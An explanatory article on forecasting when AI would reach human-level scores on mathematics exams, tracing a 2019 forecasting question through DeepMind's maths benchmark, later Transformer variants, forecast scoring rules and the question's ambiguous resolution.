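# Forecasting when AI will reach human-level scores on benchmark tasks such as high school mathematics exams

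## The question: when will a neural network pass a school mathematics exam?

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, of the forecasting company Parallel, published a question asking whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. It was one of 76 questions about AI progress in an open database, the last of three tools for forecasters in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* by Terraform (apparently Lagerros's user name) and Goldhaber. They had a starting point in a recent experiment from *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, in which Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) at the AI laboratory DeepMind tested a network on 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds. The network got 14 right.

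Such a forecast predicts when AI will reach a milestone, defined as a stated score on a stated test. By December 2026, AI is well past the milestone of passing a school mathematics exam. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In September, Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved. The exam question is still worth studying to see how well people predicted the answer and what passing an exam meant about a system's wider ability.

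Lagerros and Goldhaber had AI safety and policy organisations in mind. In January 2019, *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform* (Lagerros, 2019) called for test users for a website meant to help them make decisions. Researchers from OpenAI and UC Berkeley were already on it, and the best commenters won $400 and $200 every two weeks. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which funds work on threats to humanity's survival, paid for the prizes. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) list of grants includes a further $27,000 for a private platform on which safety and policy researchers could consult "superforecaster-equivalents". Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The best-known evidence about them comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Evidence on good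 forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews that evidence for lessons on accurate prediction.

Lagerros and Goldhaber also worked with users of Metaculus AI, a branch of the public forecasting site Metaculus, which had about 10,000 registered users at the time. They said they cared about "society getting the transition to AI right" and thought forecasting could help.

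### Why an exam and not "human-level AI"

Most people who worry about AI want to know when it will match humans in every area. That is a poor forecasting question because nobody could agree afterwards on whether it had happened. Parallel's *Open Problems*, a list of difficulties in defining terms, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as its main example of a big, vague, important word. One remedy the company considered was to give each meaning of the word its own label (AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on).

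Lagerros and Goldhaber (2019), in *Dictionary*, proposed standard definitions of AI terms so that question writers wouldn't have to settle such matters each time. They illustrated the difficulty with three questions. The first, whether AI will have a "slow take-off", is important but too vague to settle. The second, whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one year, is important and exact, but so far off that ordinary forecasting methods may not help. The third asks whether anyone will build a player of the video game StarCraft II as strong as DeepMind's AlphaStar by the end of 2020, using under $10,000 of computing. It is easy to settle but only loosely connected to what people originally wanted to know. The exam question is similar to the StarCraft one.

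Allan Dafoe had already described a good forecasting target in an appendix to the Future of Humanity Institute's 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*. A target should be specified clearly enough that no judge will later have to ask what the writer meant. Its near-term outcome should also be uncertain. People learn most when an event has a chance near 50%, and they learn little if every event on a list has a chance below 1% and none of them happens. Success on near-term questions should also be informative about success on distant ones, which is more likely when the same causes operate over both periods.

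Dafoe's hardest requirement is accuracy. Let E be the important event, or its near approach, and let Y be the reaching of the target. Then a good target has

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1.

A school exam meets the first condition, since an AI with the general abilities of an educated adult would surely pass. It may not meet the second, which requires that a system without abilities at or near that level should fail. Dafoe warned that people can sometimes "game" an indicator by reaching it while the important event is still far away.

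Some writers prefer a vague target. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for measurable, uncontroversial milestones and predicted that loose ones would become less useful as AI approached them. The author agreed that the definition was loose but could find no precise one that served the same purpose, which was to judge how long people have left to influence how AI turns out. A commenter on *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* suspected that the problem has no solution, since nobody knows what future systems will be like. An exam score avoids the dispute over definitions but leads to another over what the score means, which starts only after an AI has reached it.

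### Neural networks, benchmarks and the Transformer

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. DeepMind's 2019 network had 30 million. Training sets their values automatically. At each step, the network answers example questions, and the training program measures how far the answers are from the correct ones. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Saxton and colleagues repeated this step 500,000 times, using 1,024 questions each time.

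The examples in this process are the training data. Researchers evaluate the trained network on separate test data, because a network can do well on examples it has already seen just by memorizing them. Saxton and colleagues generated their questions with a program, and set up its random choices so that they could expect at most 2% of the test questions to have appeared in training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In the DeepMind benchmark, an answer scored 1 if it matched the correct one character for character and 0 otherwise, so a right answer in the wrong format scored 0. The state of the art is the best credible score that any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. A milestone forecast is normally a forecast of the state of the art, which affects the odds because one success by one laboratory is enough,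 however badly all other systems do.

The network tested on the British exam questions was a Transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for tasks such as translation. A Transformer turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers. In the DeepMind version, each piece was one character and each list had 512 entries. The design's distinctive step is attention, in which the network computes, for every position in the text, how much weight to give each of the other positions. It then blends their lists in those proportions, so information from the start of a question can reach the end directly. After several rounds of this, the network outputs a probability for every possible next character, adds the most likely one to its answer, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Most later language models share the design, but they work with fragments of words and are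 trained on enormous collections of ordinary text. The DeepMind network was trained only on machine-written mathematics questions.

### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single probability, while a forecast for a date or a score is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all the possible answers. The median is the value with half of the probability on either side, and the 95th percentile is the value with 5% above it. If a researcher's median for a milestone is 2025 and their 95th percentile is 2040, they think it is as likely as not to arrive by 2025 and has a 5% chance of arriving after 2040 or never.

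Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) gives a probability distribution for the best score by 2025 on a benchmark of competition problems. The combined forecast of 75 people had a median of 95.05%, with a quarter of the probability below 92.87% and a quarter above 97.15%. The result was 94.8%. The forecast's accuracy is less impressive because the question stayed open from December 2021 until 1 January 2025, and people could revise their numbers as new scores came in.

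A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. For example, 394 forecasters gave a combined probability of 70% on Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, a question about the American college admission test with a 2025 deadline, and either outcome would be compatible with perfect calibration. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. Someone who knows that 30% of AI milestones arrive on time and answers "30%" to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help predict which milestones will arrive on time.

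The Brier score penalises both faults. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and for a single yes-or-no event it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% on the SAT question would earn (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if an AI system did well and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none did. A person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 each time, which makes 0.25 a handy mark to beat.

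The square is there for a reason. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance is q but states p. The score this person should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The choice of p does not affect the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating their true belief. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The plain distance between p and the outcome is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. Under that rule, the same forecaster receives an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so does better by exaggerating.

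Even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters will be alive to receive their score. Lagerros and Goldhaber give the example of a question on whether the world will end in 2024. A forecaster has every incentive to enter the lowest probability the website allows, because they would never be scored if the world did end.

### The tests

Six tests come up again and again in forecasts about AI and mathematics. In rough order of difficulty they are:

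- GCSE papers, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16, and the source of DeepMind's 40 questions.
- GSM8K, about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.
- MATH, a 2021 benchmark of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour paper of 15 problems for students who have done well in an earlier contest, with a whole number from 0 to 999 as each answer.
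- The IMO, or International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest with six proof problems worth 42 points, and "the pinnacle of high school math competitions" in the words of Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.
- FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level problems, which the group wrote to find the limits of the best current systems.

A pupil would probably find GSM8K easier than a GCSE paper, since GSM8K needs only arithmetic and a GCSE paper includes algebra. But GSM8K poses its problems in everyday English, and a network trained only on DeepMind's stock phrasings could get a sum wrong because of a missing full stop. The 2019 Transformer answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but 69 when the researchers removed the full stop.

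## What Transformers could do in mathematics in 2019

The trouble over the missing full stop did not surprise Saxton and colleagues, who had varied the wording of the training questions little so that they could study mathematical reasoning apart from the understanding of English. They took most topics from a national school curriculum up to age 16, left out geometry to keep the questions in plain text, and added some topics that test algebra well. The collection has 56 types of question on algebra, arithmetic, calculus, comparing numbers, measurement, properties of whole numbers, polynomials and probability. One question is to solve −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372 for r, which is 4. Another is to find the probability of drawing q, q and l in that order from the letters qqqkkklkqkkk, which is 1/110.

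A program wrote the questions, usually by picking an answer at random and working backwards, because picking questions at random would have produced too many useless ones. A random pair of linear equations rarely has whole-number solutions, for example, and a product of random fractions is zero whenever one of them is. The program could also chain questions together, so that the answer to one became part of the next. In one example, f(x) = 2x + 3, h(x) = −5x − 8 and g(x) = 7x − 4. To find g(h(f(x))), a person has to see that f comes first, calculate h(f(x)) = −10x − 23, remember it, and put it into g to get −70x − 165. The benchmark's value as a test of reasoning depends on Saxton and colleagues' argument that a network would struggle to do well across many types of question without at least some of these skills.

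For each question type, the program generated 2 million training questions and 100,000 test questions. The network received each question as a string of at most 160 characters. It had to learn only from the answers that 7 is more than 6 and that brackets are evaluated first.

Interpolation tests contain new questions of the same kinds and sizes as the training questions, while extrapolation tests contain questions larger or longer than any in training, such as sums with bigger numbers or more terms. A child who has properly learned to add three-digit numbers can also add six-digit ones, so extrapolation tests help to show whether a network has learned a method.

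Saxton and colleagues compared the Transformer with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a question one character at a time and updates its memory after each one. The most common recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory). The newer RMC (relational memory core) can divide its memory into several slots. The "attentional" versions can also look back at individual parts of the question while writing the answer. The table gives the average score across question types.

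| Network | Parameters | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple LSTM | 18 million | 57% | 41% |
| Simple RMC | 38 million | 53% | 38% |
| Attentional LSTM | 24 million | 57% | 38% |
| Attentional LSTM, reading in both directions | 26 million | 58% | 42% |
| Attentional RMC, reading in both directions | 39 million | 54% | 43% |
| Transformer | 30 million | 76% | 50% |

The Transformer beat the best recurrent network by 18 percentage points on interpolation and 7 on extrapolation. Size doesn't explain the lead, since both RMCs had more parameters and did worse. Recurrent networks might have been expected to do better, because they work through a question in sequence, somewhat as a person does.

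### How the network got its answers

The Transformer was nearly perfect at rounding numbers and at picking out a particular digit, such as the tens digit. It also did well at comparing and sorting. It was worst at questions about prime numbers, which are also hard for people. When Saxton and colleagues asked for the prime factors of 235,232,673, it gave 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1487. The correct answer is 3, 13, 19 and 317,453. The network's answer looks plausible because it includes three of the right primes and its product, 278,772,351, has the right number of digits.

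The most informative results came from arithmetic. The network scored 90% or more both on adding and subtracting several numbers and on multiplying and dividing several numbers. Its score fell to about 50% when a question mixed all four operations and used brackets. The answers to the mixed questions were no larger on average, so their size does not explain the drop.

Saxton and colleagues suggested an explanation. A network can add up a long list of numbers by combining all their contributions at once. The same shortcut works for multiplication, because log(a × b) = log a + log b, but not for (3 + 5) × (2 − 7), where the network has to find 8 and −5 before multiplying. Scores also dropped on other questions with intermediate values, such as working out a polynomial for a given x. The researchers concluded that the network had not learned to carry out procedures and was using "relatively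 shallow tricks" on many types of question.

The network correctly added rows of up to six ones, but it answered 6 for 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and gave other wrong answers for longer rows. Yet its training included sums of up to ten numbers, and it correctly added the seven numbers −34, 53, −936, −297, 162, −242 and −128. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation. They guessed that the network used the differences between numbers to track its position in the sum, and failed when all the numbers were the same.

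The extrapolation results were similar. The network could often add larger numbers than those in its training data, but it failed completely when given more numbers to add. This is good evidence that it had no general method for addition. The evidence on brackets is weaker, because a score of 50% with exact marking is far too high for blind guessing and could come from a network that calculates intermediate values unreliably or from one that never calculates them.

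### A new design and a calculator

Other researchers soon tried to improve on the 76%, some by addressing a weakness in attention. When a Transformer blends information from several positions, it adds lists of numbers together, and the sum may not show which item belonged with which. A simple network of this type could confuse (a/b)/(c/d) with (a/d)/(c/b). In 2019 Schlag, Fernandez and colleagues proposed the TP-Transformer in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*. It multiplies each piece of retrieved information by a second list of numbers that represents the piece's role. The researchers found that, after training, digits above and below a fraction line had different roles. In a fraction whose denominator was itself a fraction, the bottom number had the role of a numerator, which matches the school rule for dividing by a fraction.

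The TP-Transformer scored 84.24% on the interpolation tests, and passed 95% on 25 of the 56 question types, compared with 13 for DeepMind's network. Less than half of the gain came from the new design. Schlag and colleagues also trained their network for 1.7 million steps, more than three times as long as DeepMind had. After 700,000 steps each, the TP-Transformer led an ordinary Transformer by about three points, 80.67% to 77.42%. In a later revision, they trained both for a million steps and found a gap of 2.4 points.

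For a forecaster, the effect of longer training is the more useful finding. The TP-Transformer was still improving when the researchers stopped training it after 25 days on four graphics processors, so anyone with more computing power could expect a higher score. They could expect a much smaller gain on larger problems, where the longer training and the new design together had raised the score only from 50% to 55.4%.

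Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) later used these networks to test the "shallow tricks" explanation directly. In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, they gave the networks short expressions such as (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, with a single digit for each x, and examined the numbers inside each network (its internal state) at each operator sign. If a network works out x₁ + x₂ as a step, its internal state at the plus sign should be similar for expressions with similar sums. Across all the expressions, the correlation between distance in internal state and difference in value was about 0.31 for both networks. The correlation was only 0.12 for the TP-Transformer and 0.17 for the ordinary Transformer when the researchers compared the internal state at each sign with the result of a different operation in the same expression.

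So the networks did represent some intermediate results. A correlation can't show that the networks used these results to reach their answers, and their accuracy was uneven. The ordinary Transformer got 98.5% of expressions of the form (x₁ + x₂ × x₃)/x₄ right but only 38% of the simpler x₁ + x₂ × x₃. It had trained for longer than DeepMind's network and scored higher on mixed arithmetic, at 61%. "Shallow tricks" now seems too strong a description of such networks, although nobody could have known that in 2019.

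Reiichiro Nakano got a much larger improvement by giving a Transformer a calculator. Nakano trained a new network to write out its working on the DeepMind benchmark's two types of probability question, on which the original network scored roughly 77% and 73%. Whenever the new network wrote an equals sign, an ordinary computer program calculated the expression before it and filled in the result. For example, to find the chance of drawing j, p, p, x from a bag of three x's, one j and five p's, the network would count the letters, write 3 + 1 + 5 and receive 9, then write (1/9) × (5/8) × (4/7) × (3/6) and receive 5/252.

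With the calculator, the network scored 99.7% on both types. Without it, the network scored 70% and 68%, a little below the original, though Nakano trained it for far less time on a single free graphics processor. The network had little trouble setting up the problems, and most of its errors were in the arithmetic.

The calculator did not help the network extrapolate. When questions involved drawing more letters than in training, the network scored under 6% with the calculator and about 7% without it. For a sequence of five letters, it would write only three of the five fractions. Most of its few correct answers were 0 or 1, which it could recognise from how the question looked. Nakano also found a reason to discount the original 77%. One million training questions of that type had only 1,458 different answers, and the 85 most common answers covered half the questions, so a network could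 get many right by matching a question's appearance to a familiar answer.

### Integration and the contest with Mathematica

The most impressive result of the year was in calculus, on problems well beyond a school exam for 16-year-olds. To integrate a function f is to find a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation follows simple rules, but no simple method always works for integration, and a full description of the standard algorithm runs to more than 100 pages. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, treated integration as a translation problem. They wrote each expression as a sequence with every operator before the things it acts on, which removes the need for brackets, so 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) became + 2 × 3 + 5 2. They trained a Transformer, much like DeepMind's, to turn the sequence for f into the sequence for F.

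This needed tens of millions of solved examples, and Lample and Charton produced them in three ways:

- In forward generation, they made a random function and had existing software integrate it, which limited them to problems the software could solve.
- In backward generation, they made a random function F and differentiated it, which is always possible and very fast.
- They also combined known integrals with the rule for integration by parts, ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG, where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. If they already had the integral of fG, the rule gave them the integral of Fg.

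In testing, the network proposed 1, 10 or 50 candidate answers to each problem. A program checked them, and the problem counted as solved if any candidate was correct. Lample and Charton compared the network with three commercial mathematics packages on 500 problems of each kind. Some were differential equations, which are solved by finding a function from an equation involving its derivatives. The highest derivative in the equation is the first in a "first-order" equation and the second in a "second-order" one.

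| System | Integration | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica (30 seconds per problem) | 84.0% | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Maple | 67.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Matlab | 65.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Transformer, 1 candidate | 98.4% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Transformer, 10 candidates | 99.6% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| Transformer, 50 candidates | 99.6% | 97.0% | 81.0% |

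Facebook AI (2020), where Lample and Charton worked, announced the first AI system to solve advanced equations "using symbolic reasoning". The lab suggested that the apparent limits of neural networks "may be limitations of imagination, not technology".

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the achievement was impressive but the comparison was misleading. *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019) points out that all the integration problems in the comparison came from backward generation. The derivative of a complicated function is usually much longer than the function, so the typical problem was a very long expression with a short integral. The problems averaged 70 symbols, and the answers averaged 21. Few Mathematica users need to solve such problems, so its makers had little reason to prepare for them.

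Lample and Charton found that a network trained only on backward examples solved 27.5% of the forward problems, even with 50 candidates. It had learned that integrals are shorter than the functions being integrated, and it failed on textbook cases such as x⁵ sin(x). A network trained only on forward examples solved 17.2% of the backward problems. Training on all three kinds of example raised the score on forward problems to 94.3%.

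Davis had other objections:

- Most long expressions have no integral that one can write with the usual functions. The network always gives an answer, so it would be wrong on nearly all of them, while Mathematica would give up or run out of time.
- Mathematica also looks for solutions among more specialised functions. The contest problems never needed them, so the network had a much smaller space to search.
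- Some hard-looking problems are easy after simplification. The expression sin²(y) + cos²(y) always equals 1, however complicated y is, and so its integral is just x. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify problems first and could not have solved this kind.
- The training examples had one variable and whole-number constants from −5 to 5. Davis was all but certain that the network could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), which a good high-school calculus student can do.

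The first objection is the least serious, because a program can differentiate the network's answer and reject it if the result doesn't match the original function. Davis replied that this check needs powerful software for simplifying expressions. The objection to the choice of problems is much stronger, and later work supports it. On the integrals in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021), Mathematica scored 98.30% and a combination of eight neural networks scored 99.79%, a far smaller gap. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) also questions the test, because the generated expressions can be so alike that the test problems may not be independent of the training problems.

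Davis was a little harsh in comparing the system to "the worst possible student in a calculus class", one who has learned no rules or concepts but has looked at 80 million examples. The network trained on forward examples solved some problems that the software used to produce those examples could not, so it had learned to do more than imitate that software. Still, it did well only on tests for which Lample and Charton could generate similar examples.

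### Two real exams

Machine-written tests don't show how well a network would do on questions that people wrote for pupils. Saxton and colleagues also tried their Transformer on a real exam, although they considered it "not plausible" that a network with its training would do well, because the wording would be too unfamiliar.

The 40 questions came from four higher-tier GCSE papers set by the exam board Edexcel in 2012 and 2013, excluding questions with a graph, table or figure. Almost all were algebra, such as "Expand (2x + 1)(x − 4)" or making t the subject of 2(d − t) = 4t + 7. None involved geometry or everyday situations. The network solved the simultaneous equations 5x + 2y = 11 and 4x − 3y = 18. But it factorised y² − 10y + 16 as 1(y − 2)(y + 4) instead of (y − 2)(y − 8), and got no credit for the correct factor.

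Its 14 correct answers make 35%, but a sample of 40 questions gives only a rough estimate of how it would do on others like them. The standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 50% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The 70% in Lagerros and Goldhaber's question needs 28 correct answers out of 40. Even a network with a true success rate of 50% would get that many less than 1% of the time, so luck with the questions could not have closed the gap.

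Saxton and colleagues equated 35% with a grade E, using a table of "uniform marks", a scale onto which exam boards convert raw marks. In raw marks, 35% would have earned a C on Pearson's higher-tier papers in both June and November 2012. It equals 70 marks out of 200, and Pearson set the boundary for a C at 52 in June and, as its *GCSE Full Course (Linear Specification) Grade Boundary Marks* (2012) shows, at 46 in November. Neither grade means very much for a selection of questions without diagrams.

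In *DeepMind AI Flunks High School Math Test*, Tian (2019) reported that all the networks scored around 35%, though the DeepMind researchers gave the exam only to the Transformer. In *Mathematical Reasoning Challenges Artificial Intelligence*, O'Neill (2019) interviewed an expert who thought such verdicts were perhaps a little unfair but was not surprised by the result.

The researchers ended with a guarded forecast that gave no date. They wrote that a standard neural network might be able to hold "the knowledge necessary to excel" in unseen exams if the training questions reflected the exam syllabus and the network could take in pictures. They expected its mistakes to differ from those of schoolchildren.

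Results on a second exam were less encouraging for neural networks. *SemEval 2019 Task 10* (Hopkins, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) was a competition on practice papers for the mathematics section of the SAT. It provided 2,778 questions for training and 1,082 for testing, with the original wording and diagrams. The winning system, AiFu, got 45% right, compared with 17% for guessing. It scored 71% on algebra in purely mathematical language, but only 25% on algebra about everyday situations (17% for guessing) and 27% on geometry (21% for guessing).

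AiFu mostly used hand-written rules to turn each question into a logical formula, which a conventional program then solved. It used a neural network to guess the answer only when this method failed. Another team relied much more on learning. It trained a neural network on over 600,000 questions made by varying existing ones, but its system scored 15%, worse than random guessing. About a hundred participants dropped out after receiving the questions.

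Hopkins and colleagues concluded that learned systems worked mainly on narrow, repetitive question sets, while hand-written rules did better on realistic ones but took great effort to extend. They also doubted that more data would help, because even 50 practice SATs had been hard to find and digitise, and nobody would be able to find millions.

### What a careful forecaster could have concluded

At the end of 2019, the answer to the 70% question depended heavily on what counted as the exam. If it meant text-only algebra like DeepMind's 40 questions, a competent team could probably have reached 70% within a year or so without any new idea. A program can easily generate millions of questions on expanding, factorising and rearranging in the exam's wording. Lample and Charton had raised a score from 27.5% to 94.3% just by making the training examples resemble the test, and Nakano's calculator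 had removed most of the arithmetic errors on two types of question. The main uncertainty was whether anyone would bother, since such a system would have had little use or scientific interest.

Complete exam papers were harder. The best result on realistic questions was AiFu's 45%, which relied on hand-written rules that would not transfer easily to a different exam. No system could reliably connect a diagram to the text, and training on millions of examples was not possible for everyday word problems. A forecaster who required a single neural network to handle a complete paper had good reason to put the chance of success by 2021 well below 50%.

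The trend in scores was a poor basis for extrapolation, because it consisted of a handful of results over less than a year. Scores on the DeepMind benchmark had risen by eight points in a few months, but largely through longer training. Scores were even harder to compare with pupils' when a network could produce many candidate answers and a program checked them. Lample and Charton's network solved 81% of second-order differential equations with 50 attempts but 41% with one, which is all a pupil gets in an exam.

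All the Transformers in these experiments were trained from scratch, and only on machine-generated mathematics. None had first learned from large amounts of ordinary text, as the systems that later raised scores did, so the experiments gave little evidence about how a system trained on such text first would handle a word problem. A forecaster could have noticed this gap at the time. Replacing a recurrent network with a two-year-old design had also just added 18 points to the best score on a new benchmark, which was a good reason to leave some probability for methods that nobody had yet tried on school mathematics.

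## Defining the milestone and deciding whether it was reached

Lagerros and Goldhaber expected trouble over what counted as the exam. After a year of writing questions about AI, they thought most earlier public attempts had gone wrong in ways that made the answers less informative, and so had many of their own. They called the task of turning a vague concern into an exact question "an unsolved problem", and sorted the common failures into types:

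- Ambiguous terms can mean several things. Examples are "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge", meaning knowledge that programmers put into a system by hand.
- Missing cases are outcomes that the rules don't cover. Suppose the answer is yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article might find that the software is better at transcribing HR meetings but worse at most other things.
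- Unintended resolutions fit the wording but miss the point. One question asked whether an incident in the South China Sea, where several states have rival claims, would cause loss of life. A battleship that ran over a fishing boat by accident would have made the answer yes.
- Trivial pathways make the answer depend on something uninteresting. Few people were trying to build a program that plays the video game Angry Birds better than humans, so a forecast of its arrival was mostly a forecast of whether anyone would bother.
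- Badly chosen thresholds put the question where there is little to learn. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may be much later than the date for 99.999%, because of a few odd jobs that nobody cares about.

The exam question was open to all of these. A "high school mathematics exam" could be a few pages of algebra or a complete paper with diagrams, and "by 2021" could mean the start or the end of that year. Even an easy milestone could go unreached if laboratories had no interest in school algebra. Lagerros and Goldhaber admitted that the question looked vulnerable but rated its robustness "high" because they had attached detailed resolution conditions, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened.

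Professional question writers have these problems too. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI systems for research and forecasting, estimates that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions, for ambiguity or other reasons. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 AI questions. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Some of the others were not due yet, since the longest ran for more than six years.

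### Three ways to a yes

Under Lagerros and Goldhaber's conditions, the answer to the exam question would be yes if any one of these things happened by 2021:

- Someone credibly reported a neural model that scored at least 70% on "the task suite" in the DeepMind paper.
- A council of experts judged it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried.
- A neural model achieved a result on another benchmark that the council judged, with 95% confidence, to be equally impressive.

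The rule about what a laboratory could build covers cases where a system is feasible but nobody has built it. Lagerros and Goldhaber gave the example of someone predicting in 2000 that, by 2020, a program could learn to play the board game Othello better than any human just by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go this way, could very plausibly have done the same with Othello, but nobody had built a powerful Othello player using this method. A strict judge would mark the forecast wrong even though the forecaster was right about the technology.

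The rule about equally impressive results exists because researchers often drop one benchmark for another, and the record on the old one then stops rising. Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted forecasters to think about the speed of progress rather than which benchmark would be popular.

Both rules need judges, so the two set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers whose verdicts any forecasting project could request. They planned for at least five members at first and perhaps 20 later, drawn from different organisations and technical fields, and all at least doctoral students. The council would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Parallel would handle the administration and add the verdicts to its public dictionary of AI terms, where they could guide later cases.

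A council makes more questions answerable, but it also changes what forecasters are predicting. They have to predict whether the judges will be 95% sure that a laboratory could build the model, which is a much stricter test than whether a laboratory could build it. If every member puts the chance at 90%, the answer is no. Majority voting can also give odd results. If five members put the chance at 99%, 97%, 96%, 80% and 60%, the answer is yes because three are above 95%, even though the average estimate is only 86%.

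It is also hard to judge what a laboratory could do. In *Atari early*, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts tried to decide whether AI could already play "all Atari games", a milestone from a 2016 survey. The researcher had to guess which games the survey's respondents had in mind, and then whether a well-resourced laboratory could master them all within a year. The researcher concluded that the task was "more likely than not" feasible. That may be the strongest conclusion anyone can justify in such a case, but it is far below the 95% that Lagerros and Goldhaber's standard requires, so a council using that standard would have had to vote no.

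The council does not seem to have lasted. Four years later, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposed a "resolution council" to settle questions that could not otherwise be resolved.

### How the question came out

Neither Lagerros and Goldhaber nor the council appears to have published a verdict on the exam question, so readers have to apply the rules to the published scores themselves. The first difficulty is the phrase "the task suite", which Saxton and colleagues used for their collection of machine-written problems. They described the 40 GCSE questions separately, as an outside check. On a literal reading, a network could therefore meet the condition without being tested on the exam questions.

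The literal reading has a gap of its own. The collection has 56 interpolation tests, one for each type of question, and 15 extrapolation tests, and the rules don't say how to combine them. If w is the weight given to interpolation, the score of DeepMind's Transformer is

76w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 26w,

which reaches 70 when w is at least 20/26, or about 77%. If all 71 tests count equally, w is 56/71, or about 79%, and the network's score is 70.5%. On that reading it had passed by half a point before anyone wrote the question. If the interpolation average and the extrapolation average count equally, it scored 63% and failed.

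The TP-Transformer of Schlag and colleagues did better. Hu and Yu (2020) achieved a larger gain in *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* by connecting a Transformer to SymPy, a free mathematics library. Given a question, their network generates a short program that picks out the expressions and names the SymPy functions to apply to them. To find the common denominator of 25/13728 and 121/1248, for example, the system takes the two denominators and computes their lowest common multiple. If the program fails to run, the system uses the network's direct answer instead.

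For each training problem, a search procedure tried up to 100,000 candidate programs and kept those whose output matched the known answer. The network learned from these programs, so nobody had to write examples, and it then generated better candidates for the next search. After five rounds, the search had found working programs for 42.3% of the problems.

The table shows three systems' scores under each reading. The middle two rows combine the published averages in the ways just described.

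| Reading of "the task suite" | DeepMind's Transformer | TP-Transformer | System of Hu and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation tests only | 76% | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| All 71 tests, counted equally | 70.5% | 78.1% | 86.1% |
| The two averages, counted equally | 63% | 69.8% | 82.9% |
| Extrapolation tests only | 50% | 55.4% | 77.3% |
| The 40 exam questions | 35% | not tested | not tested |

Only the combination with SymPy passed 70% on extrapolation, and it is debatable whether such a system is "a neural model". The TP-Transformer that Hu and Yu trained themselves scored 52% without the library, so the library and the programs that used it added 25 points. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* describes a similar disagreement. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts counted two milestones, sorting very large lists efficiently and writing good Python code, as not reached, because the survey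 had specified a certain type of neural network and the successful systems worked differently. The post's author counted them as reached. Readers interested in what machines can do will tend to agree with the author, but those interested in what neural networks can learn have good reason to agree with Stein-Perlman.

A smaller problem is that Hu and Yu presented their work at a 2020 workshop but did not post it in the main public archive until March 2022, so a strict judge might ask when it became a credible report. Other evidence makes this less important. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues report in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that Henighan and colleagues had found by 2020 that large Transformers could easily solve the vast majority of the DeepMind problems, excluding those with astronomically large numbers.

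Under the written rules, the answer is yes, and on the most natural readings it was already yes when the question appeared. Lagerros and Goldhaber had warned about this kind of unintended resolution. A forecaster who read the rules closely should have given a probability near 100%, much higher than the title alone would justify.

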